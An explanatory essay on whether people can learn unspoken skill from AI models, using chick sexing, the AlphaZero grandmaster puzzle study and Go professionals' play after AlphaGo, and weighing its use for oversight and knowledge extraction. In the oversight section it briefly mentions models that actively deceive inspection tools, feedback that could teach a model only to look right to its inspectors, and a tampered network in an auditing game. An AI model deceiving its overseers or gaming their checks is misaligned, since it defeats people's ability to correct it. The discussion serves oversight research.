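# Can skill that people learn from an AI model, but cannot put into words, serve oversight and knowledge extraction?

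## What is skill without words, and what is it wanted for?

Chick sexers are hatchery workers who sort day-old chickens into males and females. Egg producers want to remove the males early to avoid paying for their feed, but a rooster's comb does not show until about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan found a way to tell the sexes apart right away, by opening the chick's vent with their thumbs and inspecting a bump the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe professionals who handle about 1,000 birds an hour, look at each for perhaps half a second, and sort more than 98% correctly. In many cases they have no idea how they do it. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, relays what one sexer said about a difficult bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

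Chick sexers can partly describe what they see. Some call males "round" and females "pointy", and Biederman and Shiffrar later got a short rule from a veteran that covers most birds. But none of the five professionals they interviewed remembered learning from a diagram. They had learned by sexing live chicks while experts checked the results. By their own estimates, they reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but needed years more for the rarest types. They had acquired tacit skill, which is the ability to reliably tell cases apart, or choose well, without being able to adequately state the basis for doing so. Articulation means stating that basis in words or measurements, so that other people can apply it without the original training. "Round" and "pointy" are not enough for that, because a beginner does not know where to look.

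People can now learn skill of this kind from AI models. A trained model is a program whose many internal numbers have been adjusted to fit examples, and it may become better than any expert at choosing a chess move or at detecting something in a photograph of an eye. Someone who studies its answers for long enough can acquire part of the ability, sometimes without knowing which cues they are using. People might want this skill to gain the model's knowledge, or to check models and find their errors.

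### Reliable by what standard?

When chick sexers at a hatchery disagreed about an ambiguous bird, they cut it open on the spot and looked at its sex organs to see who was right. This gave them ground truth. In work with AI models, ground truth means the right answer, established without using the model's opinion.

Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for a known answer. Biederman and Shiffrar showed five professional chick sexers 18 pictures of chick genitals, taken from a set that an earlier researcher had made to show rare and difficult types. All five called the same female a male, probably because the angle of the picture made a hollow bump look rounded. If a vote among sexers had been the answer key, all five would have been marked correct on that picture.

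The percentage of right answers can mislead too. A sexer who calls every chick male will score 90% on a tray of 90 males and 10 females. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a sorter ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. If a sexer rates how male five chicks look, and gives the three males 9, 7 and 4 and the two females 5 and 2, the male has the higher rating in five of the six possible male-female pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a person who only answers "male" or "female", the AUC is the average of the share of males called male and the share of females called female. For the sexer who calls every chick male, those shares are 1 and 0, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

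An AUC measures a learner's agreement with the labels, which may be wrong. If the labels are the model's own answers, a high AUC shows that the learner judges like the model, but not whether either is right.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The word "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and he explained this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on a pattern of small muscular acts to stay upright. She knows these acts only through what they achieve together, and can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of what they are. Polanyi thought recognition works the same way, and that we know a face by relying on features we don't attend to. When he wrote, the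 British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was at best one clue among others.

Polanyi's best-known medical example, from his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees mostly ribs. After a while he begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs, and eventually he can make out scars, chronic infections and signs of acute disease. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi held that these lists are useless until the student has learned to apply them at the bedside.

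Polanyi thought that the clues could be found, at least in part. He accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that taking an appearance apart deepens our understanding of it, provided we then put it together again. But he claimed that we can have the skill before anyone has done this, and that a list of the parts leaves out the knack of combining them. Horsey argues further that the impression of recognising a thing "as a whole" is misleading. Practised readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Yet in experiments where people had to say whether a word named a flower, they often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they had been turning letters into sounds without noticing. Applying this finding to chicken sexing relies on an analogy, so the argument is suggestive rather than conclusive. If it holds, a person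 who reports going by nothing in particular may well be using definite cues that somebody else could find.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had made a related point in the 1940s by separating knowing how (to swim, to argue, to sex a chick) from knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a truth and then following it. Consulting a truth can itself be done well or stupidly, and if doing it well required consulting a further truth first, nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* treats this regress as his most famous objection, and most academic philosophers came to agree that the two sorts of knowledge are largely independent. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in a 2001 paper, defending the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how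 to*, traces the current debate to that paper. The dispute matters little here, because on either account the chick sexer has knowledge that she cannot give a stranger in a sentence.

### Not yet said, hard to say, impossible to say

Much confusion comes from using "tacit" for three different situations. Sometimes nobody has yet put the basis of a skill into words, although someone could. Sometimes a statement of it exists, or could exist, but is too long or too fine-grained for a person to use. There may also be skills whose basis no statement could capture. The sociologist Harry Collins makes partly similar distinctions in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. "Relational" tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. "Somatic" tacit knowledge belongs to the body. For example, physicists can describe how a bicycle stays up, but no rider can compute fast enough to use the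 description. "Collective" tacit knowledge depends on judgements that a community shares and that shift with context.

Psychologists have shown in the laboratory that people learn things they cannot report. *Meaningful Models* (Condry, 2016) traces research on this "implicit learning" to Arthur Reber's work in the late 1960s. Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. They could then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical better than chance, but could not state the rules. Polanyi drew on older experiments. In one, Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. In another, Hefferline and colleagues found that a person can learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch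 too slight to feel.

These results establish that people may be unable to state a skill they have. They don't suggest that the skill is impossible to state, since in every case the experimenter could state it. Reber had written the grammar, and Hefferline's group recorded the twitch by amplifying its electrical trace a million times. An observer with the right equipment may therefore be able to describe a skill that the skilled person can't.

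*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that some knowledge really is impossible to put into words. (LLMs are large language models, the programs behind chatbots.) It cites expert systems, programs into which engineers spent decades trying to write specialists' knowledge as rules, and concludes that the effort failed because this kind of knowledge cannot be written down, rather than because there was too much of it. This seems too quick. We would also expect decades of failure if the rules were merely very long, or if the experts were the wrong people to ask.

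The word "impossible" raises a further difficulty when the skill comes from a model, because the model's stored numbers already describe completely what it does. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains that a common type of neural network amounts to a patchwork of flat pieces, each with its own simple formula. He also argues that what such networks learn is often misaligned with the natural variables of the subject. A doctor who read every stored number would learn nothing from them, so the model's knowledge counts as hard to put into words. The human learner's version may be easier to put into words, since the learner may have picked up something simpler.

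Philosophers also dispute whether a machine can have tacit knowledge at all. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reviews the argument, including Collins's doubts and Budding's (2025) claim that language models can meet one philosopher's technical definition. Nothing below depends on the answer, because what matters here is whether the person's skill is useful, and one can test that directly.

### How a model can teach without explaining

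A model that cannot explain itself can still teach by pointing at examples. Polanyi noted that when a teacher defines a word this way, the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell. A model-taught learner is a person trained on examples that a model chose, labelled, altered or solved.

The simplest method is labels with feedback. The learner looks at a case, guesses, sees the label and goes on to the next, perhaps several hundred times. The chick sexers trained the same way, except that their labels came from a different source.

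A model can also choose the examples that people learn from. It can score thousands of cases and pick out prototypes, the ones that show its concept most strongly, or search for types that a learner would rarely meet. Biederman and Shiffrar proposed something similar for hatcheries, where chick sexers were spending years waiting for rare types to turn up. An album of those types would have let them compare similar ones side by side.

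A program can alter an image little by little until the model classifies it differently, and the learner can then compare the two versions. This partly solves the beginner's problem of knowing where to look, provided the program has not changed several things at once.

Lastly, a model can supply worked solutions. This suits tasks such as chess, where the aim is to find a good move and there is no label to learn. The learner studies a position, commits to a plan, and then compares it with the line of play that the model rates highest.

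All four methods leave Polanyi's gap for the learner to close, and the learner may pick up the wrong cue. If the males in a set of training photographs also look brighter, a learner can score well by judging brightness instead of sex, and both learner and teacher might miss the mistake.

Some doctors doubt that a machine can properly pass on tacit skill. In *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, Papadimos, Hsu and Pappada (2026) argue that such knowledge depends on trust and close contact with a mentor, and that current models cannot fully replace an instructor. The paper is an editorial and reports no trial. Its argument is persuasive for bedside medicine, which includes motivation, ethics and dealing with families, but less so for sorting pictures, a narrower skill that people seem to learn mostly by practising and having their answers checked.

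### Learning from a model and learning about it

So far we have discussed skill learned from a model, which is the ability to judge cases as the model does. Skill about a model is the ability to recognise when or how the model goes wrong. A doctor might read eye photographs just as a network does but have no sense of when to distrust it, while a technician who cannot read the photographs might notice that the network fails on blurred ones.

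A learner can match a model's accuracy and still be unable to catch its mistakes. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the model and the learner are each right in 90 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, the learner will disagree with the model on about nine of the model's ten mistakes, and will also wrongly object to about nine of its right answers. If the learner has instead copied the model perfectly, including its mistakes, the learner is still right in 90 cases but catches none of the ten mistakes. An inherited error is a mistake that a person makes because the model that taught them made it, and a person who copies the model more closely will inherit more of its errors.

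### Two aims and what they demand

The plan of getting knowledge out of models is called microscope AI, a term coined by Nick Cammarata. Evan Hubinger (2019) described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, as he understood it from Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks. People train a model to predict a body of data, inspect it to find out what it has learned, and use those insights to decide what to do, instead of building a system that acts in the world. Olah likes to illustrate the difference with Google Translate. People ordinarily use its translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language implicit in it. Olah expected, though, that microscopes would probably lose out to systems that act. In Hubinger's account, people inspect the network with software tools that look inside it. Teaching people from the model's examples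 is another way to get its knowledge out, but they gain that knowledge as a trained eye, and there may be no written finding.

The other aim is oversight, in which people check a model's outputs or behaviour to find and correct its errors. Tacit skill would contribute an experienced inspector's sense that something is off. Hubinger describes a version in which researchers examine a model before release and discard it if it has learned the wrong thing, which he expects to help as long as the model is not actively deceiving their tools. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague has to work out what has changed without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger also considers giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as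 on the answer itself, which risks teaching it only to look right to the person inspecting it.

Together, these aims require people to be able to communicate a skill, audit it, build on it and use it to catch the model's errors.

Microscope AI depends heavily on communication, because knowledge that one person can use but not explain does not reach the others who have to act on it. Britain had this problem in 1940, when it urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Horsey recounts that there were too few expert spotters and that they did not know how they had acquired the skill or how to pass it on, so the training centres had to work partly by trial and error. Oversight needs less communication, since a small team of inspectors might be enough, but they still have to tell the engineers what needs fixing.

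Both aims need auditing, meaning that somebody else can check whether a judgement is sound. Someone extracting knowledge has to rule out that the model has picked up a quirk of its data, and an overseer who overrules a model has to be able to show that the model was wrong. A track record provides part of this check. One hatchery in the 1960s paid chick sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error, so anyone below about 97% accuracy earned nothing. But a track record shows how reliable a sexer is overall, not whether a particular chick was sexed correctly, and it requires ground truth that is easy to get. Bird-watchers, who learn to identify distant birds by a general look they call "jizz", usually want some objective confirmation as well. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised, which turned out at close range to be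 a very common species that had lost its tail.

Building on a skill matters mainly for microscope AI. Scientists who want to use a finding need to measure it, investigate what causes it and combine it with other results. Hatcheries never needed any of that, and an overseer who reliably spots bad outputs can do the job without contributing to a theory.

Oversight is meant to catch errors. Microscope AI also requires people to catch errors, but mostly when they extract knowledge from the model, before they start to rely on it. Of the skills people might want to learn from a model, this is the one it is least suited to teach, because the learner needs a source of judgement that did not come from the model, whether ground truth, prior expertise or long experience of where the model fails.

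## What did chess grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became far stronger than any person. A group of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, wanted to know whether it had learned ideas that people lack, and whether people could pick them up from examples. They searched its network for such ideas, turned them into puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions, and 24 of 51 new ones after studying the solutions. These counts come from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which gave the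 results as percentages.

### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to try out sequences of moves and replies, focusing mostly on the promising ones. It ends with one chosen line of play and a record of others that looked worse.

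Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns the position into a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, one of which, layer 19, produces 16,384 activations. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Researchers have found many known concepts in networks this way, but the method will miss any concept that a network stores in a more complex form.

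To find the weights without telling the program what to look for, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero chose with a line that it rejected. Suppose AlphaZero's plan is to give its pieces more freedom. Positions along the chosen line should then score higher for that concept than positions at the same depth of the rejected line. Write z⁺(t) for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻(t) for those of the rejected line, and v for the weights. The condition is then

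v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t), for every t up to the end of the line.

If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. Many lists of weights will satisfy these conditions, and the researchers took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This leaves most of the weights at zero. As a toy example, take a network with only three activations. If they are (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) on the rejected one, a weight of 1 on the middle number and 0 on the others is enough to tell the lines apart. (As printed, the condition also allows a tie, which a list of zeros would satisfy, so the actual search must have required some margin.)

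Weights that separate only one pair of lines could easily do so by accident. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one a move or more later, and required the same weights to separate the chosen line from all of them. They also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, favoured different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something about those positions late in its training.

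### Which concepts are new, and which can anyone learn?

Most results of such a search are useless for teaching, because some of the weights fit only a single position and others pick out ideas that every strong player already has. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game.

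Schut and colleagues first tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. They collected prototypes, positions where the concept's weights separate AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the finished version's on fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. Pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, for comparison, also improved, but much less. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil reached a level that takes between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training in ordinary self-play. The teachability test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

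The test for novelty compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights, first from the AlphaZero directions and then from the human ones. A concept passed only if the AlphaZero directions gave a smaller error than the human ones, however many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier test, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

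The novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it does not show that the concept is unknown to humans. A grandmaster may know a manoeuvre that rarely appears in games because opponents avoid it. Schut and colleagues accept that the surviving concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that they can still be new in how they apply to particular arrangements of pieces. The teachability test has a different weakness, because it used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the learner, and people may not quickly learn the same things that such a network does.

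Prototypes work well as puzzles because chess players already train by solving positions that share a theme. In one example, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but in AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

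### The lesson and the scores

The experiment had three phases. In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. In phase 2, the players went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play shown. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, never told the players which puzzles shared a concept, and asked them to write down their thinking.

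| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's results differ slightly between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint gives a score of 44% after the lesson, which is 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still prints a gain of 6 points. One puzzle seems to have been dropped between versions, but this doesn't affect the argument.

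A larger problem is that the standard error in the journal version looks too small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and the total gain across these 13 concepts was 11 puzzles. Any whole-number changes that fit these results give a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. That is still more than chance would usually produce. A cruder calculation gives weaker evidence. If the lesson had no effect, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about one time in 18.

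The individual rows deserve even less weight. Grandmaster 1, who started at zero, gained most, and grandmaster 4, who started highest, gained least. Luck alone tends to produce this pattern, because someone who has an unusually bad first test will probably do better on the next. The pattern is therefore not good evidence that the weakest pupil had the most to learn.

So the players probably did improve, but it is less clear that AlphaZero's concepts were the reason. No grandmaster took the later test without the lesson, and none had a lesson made of random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison when they taught neural networks. The puzzles were assigned at random, so the later ones were not easier by design, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, they could easily have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues list uneven difficulty and overthinking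 among the factors that may have affected the scores.

The researchers also raise the possibility that phase 2 simply primed the players to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. This is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out priming. The researchers had looked for concepts in positions where even two versions of AlphaZero favoured different moves, and a player who had just seen a dozen natural-looking answers fail would have good reason to distrust the next one. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have checked for priming without recruiting anyone else, by also testing each player on another grandmaster's puzzles. Equal gains on taught and untaught concepts would have pointed to a general change of attitude.

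The grandmasters named in the preprint also include Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who had already co-authored papers on AlphaZero, so not all of them were new to the system. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is a reasonable description. It gives some evidence that top experts can get better at predicting a model's choices after seeing a few worked examples.

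### A bishop's detour

One concept that a grandmaster apparently learned includes a puzzle in which White is about to play the ninth move. The grandmaster suggested 9.Be3, which moves the bishop to e3 to fight for the centre. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5. Black moves a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which makes Black's king less secure.

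The pawn's advance matters a great deal three moves later, when White lets Black take the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Players sometimes give up a queen, normally to force a quick win, but here White just keeps bringing out pieces. AlphaZero calculates that White is better off with the pawn on h6, and would be lost if the pawn were still on its starting square.

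Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, close to White's own king, despite the usual advice to keep the king sheltered. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first and solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in phase 1, but solved two of four in phase 3.

The grandmasters did not learn some other concepts. The preprint describes one whose puzzles have the answers 33.g4 and 18.a4, which are pawn advances on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. A player comparing only the moves would have found little similarity. It is hard to tell why any particular lesson failed. People may be unable to learn the concept, four examples may be too few, or the player may have been given harder puzzles in phase 3. The preprint also acknowledges that some of the puzzles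 were poor.

### Was it tacit?

The grandmasters talked fluently about individual moves, unlike the chick sexer who saw nothing there but knew the bird was a cockerel. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, one grandmaster explained that 21.Qd2 keeps a Black knight out of e4, protects f4 and leaves the queen better placed for a later push to b4. A strong player could follow and check every part of this explanation.

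Nobody managed to state the concept that makes 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 two cases of the same thing. Schut and colleagues tried, writing that in both puzzles White makes a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. This is true of both positions, but it would not help a player new to the puzzles find the moves, since most positions offer several quiet moves that improve a piece, and the description doesn't specify when the sacrifice will work. They admit that the exact common element is unclear. They also drew a graph of how the concept relates to known ones, and found links to controlling space and to recapturing material. These links give a rough idea of what the concept involves, but they don't put it into words.

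The researchers expected that a truly novel concept might need a new term, so they relied on the champions' ability to see patterns in examples instead of trying to put the concepts into words. The study provides little evidence about whether the concepts can be described, because nobody in it was asked to describe them.

It is also possible that the players acquired no tacit skill of the intended kind. A grandmaster might have learned a lesson that is easy to state, such as "look for a small provocation before the natural developing move", and used it to solve a couple of puzzles. One could test this by mixing unseen puzzles from several concepts and asking the players which ones belong together. If they could sort them reliably but could not explain how, this would be good evidence that they had learned to recognise the concepts themselves.

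### Marking pupils by the teacher's answers

In this study, the correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. According to the preprint, a player who found the move for the wrong reasons got no credit, which guards against lucky guesses. But neither rule tests whether AlphaZero's move was the best one. One player disputed AlphaZero's answer to a puzzle, the pawn move 58...g4. If the player was right, the scoring would have counted a better judgement as a mistake.

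Treating AlphaZero's move as the correct answer is less worrying in chess than it would be elsewhere. Every position has a true result under perfect play, even if nobody can work it out for most of them, and AlphaZero's strength is well documented. When it chooses a different move from a human champion, the champion is usually wrong. But the puzzles were unusual positions. When even two versions of AlphaZero choose different moves, the choice may be close, and a player could miss the official answer with a move that is almost as good.

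Scoring moves by degree solves part of the problem. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) scores a move by how much it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning, compared with the best move a superhuman program can find. If the program's move gives a 60% chance of winning, a move that gives 59.5% loses half a percentage point and one that gives 40% loses 20 points. A score based only on whether moves match the program's would count both as equally wrong.

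But the program still supplies both percentages, so a pupil who makes the same mistake as the program will get full marks for it. Scoring with a program other than the teacher helps only to the extent that the two programs make different mistakes.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Game records can show whether people who study a program for years play differently as a result, which a few dozen puzzles cannot. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) notes that games are still one of the few areas where machine-made strategies have visibly shaped human ones. The richest records come from Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and free programs of similar design followed in 2017.

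Shin and colleagues studied 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals between 2014 and 2020. The average move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points. AlphaGo's victory gave the players new games to study, but their own moves did not improve meaningfully until October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out. AlphaGo's published games showed only which moves it had made, while the free programs also let players see how each alternative changed the estimated chance of winning and how the program would reply to it.

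The researchers conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. "Reasoning" may be too strong a word, because the programs gave evaluations and continuations but did not explain them in words. A player could enter a position from a recent game, try a move, see the evaluation fall and try another. This is more like a chick sexer's apprenticeship than a lecture. Greater access and the passage of time may also explain some of the improvement.

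*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Go players who were serving in the Korean army when free Go programs appeared and could not use them. These players did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to a general rise in standards.

### Copied moves or better judgement?

Go professionals might have improved only by memorising what the programs play. This would still help them, but it would not be a skill, because it would fail as soon as an opponent did something unexpected. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the quality of play. The estimated quality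 hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers excluded these, the remaining 60% showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved. By move 21, 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game in the collection, so players can no longer be reciting a sequence from memory. Players' replies just after an opponent first departed from the program's preferred line improved as well.

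Players also became more willing to try new sequences of moves, and doing so hurt their play less. In each game the researchers marked the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before the superhuman programs arrived, such a move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. To check that the players weren't copying these new moves from a program, the researchers added 600,000 program-made moves to the collection, dated just before the programs arrived, and found that the trend in novelty hardly changed.

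These tests rule out the crudest kind of copying, but they are weaker evidence against copying in pieces. A Go position can be new as a whole but contain a familiar corner, and a player may have memorised how a program plays that corner. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice might still be KataGo's second choice or another program's first. The researchers claim only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation, and the evidence supports that claim.

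People probably copy AI programs' moves too. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaZero, and suggest that people are copying the program's solutions and continuing to use them. Professionals copied one another before such programs existed. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes an eighth move that was popular until 1996, when the great player Go Seigen called it poor. It disappeared from professional play soon afterwards, despite a respectable record of wins.

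Beheim's own analysis of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 finds that the programs caused only a modest and short-lived change in how games open. Shin and colleagues found large changes, but they followed games up to move 60, while Beheim's measures rely on the first two moves, where there is little room to play better or worse. Both findings could hold if professionals begin games much as before but judge the middle of the game differently.

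### Why chess looks different

Chess players had AlphaZero's games from December 2017, and a free program of the same type soon afterwards. Bilalić and colleagues looked for an effect on play in 11.6 million moves made from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. They left out the first ten moves of each game, where players mostly rely on preparation, and evaluated the rest with the program Stockfish. The best juniors improved abruptly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet became widely available. The researchers found no comparable jump among the best players after programs like AlphaZero arrived.

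Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player. He began to give up material for long-term activity, much as AlphaZero does, and went 125 games without a loss from July 2018 to October 2020. But measured by Stockfish, his moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best and still slightly less accurate than those he played in the early 2010s. He seems to have adopted some of AlphaZero's style without becoming measurably more accurate. A test that counted only how often he agreed with AlphaZero might have recorded this as progress.

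Bilalić and colleagues think Go and chess differ mainly in how much players had left to learn. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program had a rating of about 2000, far below the best human at nearly 4000, and the new programs went past 5000. Chess players had already trained for more than a decade with programs that could beat all of them, and the new type of program raised the top rating by less than 30 points. The records also end in 2021, and the last two years include the pandemic and a shift towards faster games, both of which may have hidden an improvement. If the four grandmasters learned something from their puzzles, that would be very hard to see in figures like these.

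## Can learners put the skill into words, or pass it on without them?

Nobody asked the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles to describe the concepts behind them. In other fields, researchers have asked people to explain a visual skill, or have written the explanation themselves and tested it on beginners. In one case, beginners learned a rule in a minute, and in another, a computer can measure differences that people can hardly see.

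### One sheet of instructions

Irving Biederman looked on and off for almost twenty years at a published figure of 18 chick genitals without working out how the males differed from the females. He then found Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, through a newspaper article. Biederman and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they could see the difference. A pinhead-sized bump, or "bead", bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this distinguished the sexes.

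The resulting rule combined the spot that Carlson had circled with a difference in shape that some sexers already described as "round" and "pointy". The psychologists tested it on 36 students and staff at two universities, none of whom knew anything about chick sexing. Everyone judged the 18 pictures once. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, look between or just above their ends, and call a round, full shape male and a pointed or flat one female. The sheet also had two example drawings for each sex.

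The people who read the sheet improved from 60.5% to 84% correct. Those who judged the pictures again without reading it went from 59.0% to 54.1%. The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can squeeze the bead and watch how its shape changes. The novices would not have known how to hold a chick. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the expected scores were 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. Both are well below the professionals' accuracy at work, which exceeds 98%.

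The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Before reading the sheet, the novices tended to struggle with different pictures than the professionals did. Across pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. After the novices read the sheet, it was 0.82, so they were probably using much the same cue as the professionals.

The test could have been stricter. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used to test it, and they gave the sheet to all the participants at one university and none at the other, rather than at random. But either weakness seems unlikely to account for most of a 23-point rise after a minute's reading.

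Chick sexers often can't say how they decided about a particular bird, but much of the skill could still be put into words. Some already had words for the shapes and said they looked for the bead. A beginner also needed to be shown exactly where it was. But the instruction sheet doesn't cover everything the professionals knew, especially about the rare types. One counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise the rare types by matching them to remembered examples, because the shape of the bead is unclear in those birds.

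They also explain why the main rule was so easy to teach. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and people notice such differences quickly. People are slower and less accurate at judging how long or how curved something is, and they find it very hard to learn rules that combine several unrelated features. A sheet of written instructions can therefore teach a skill that depends on one clear contrast, but it may not teach one that depends on many small differences of degree, even if it lists them all.

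A tacit skill can also start from a rule in words. In Horsey's example, a bird-watcher learns from a book that the marsh tit lacks the wing patch of the nearly identical willow tit. At first she has to check for the patch deliberately, but with practice she comes to recognise the bird at a glance.

### Naming what changed in a face

A neural network cannot circle the important spot as Carlson did. Software can highlight the pixels that most affect the network's answer, but this often reveals too little. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) tried it in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* on a network that estimates age from a photograph, and the software highlighted almost the whole face. Even more selective highlighting shows only which feature matters, not how that feature would have to change to alter the answer.

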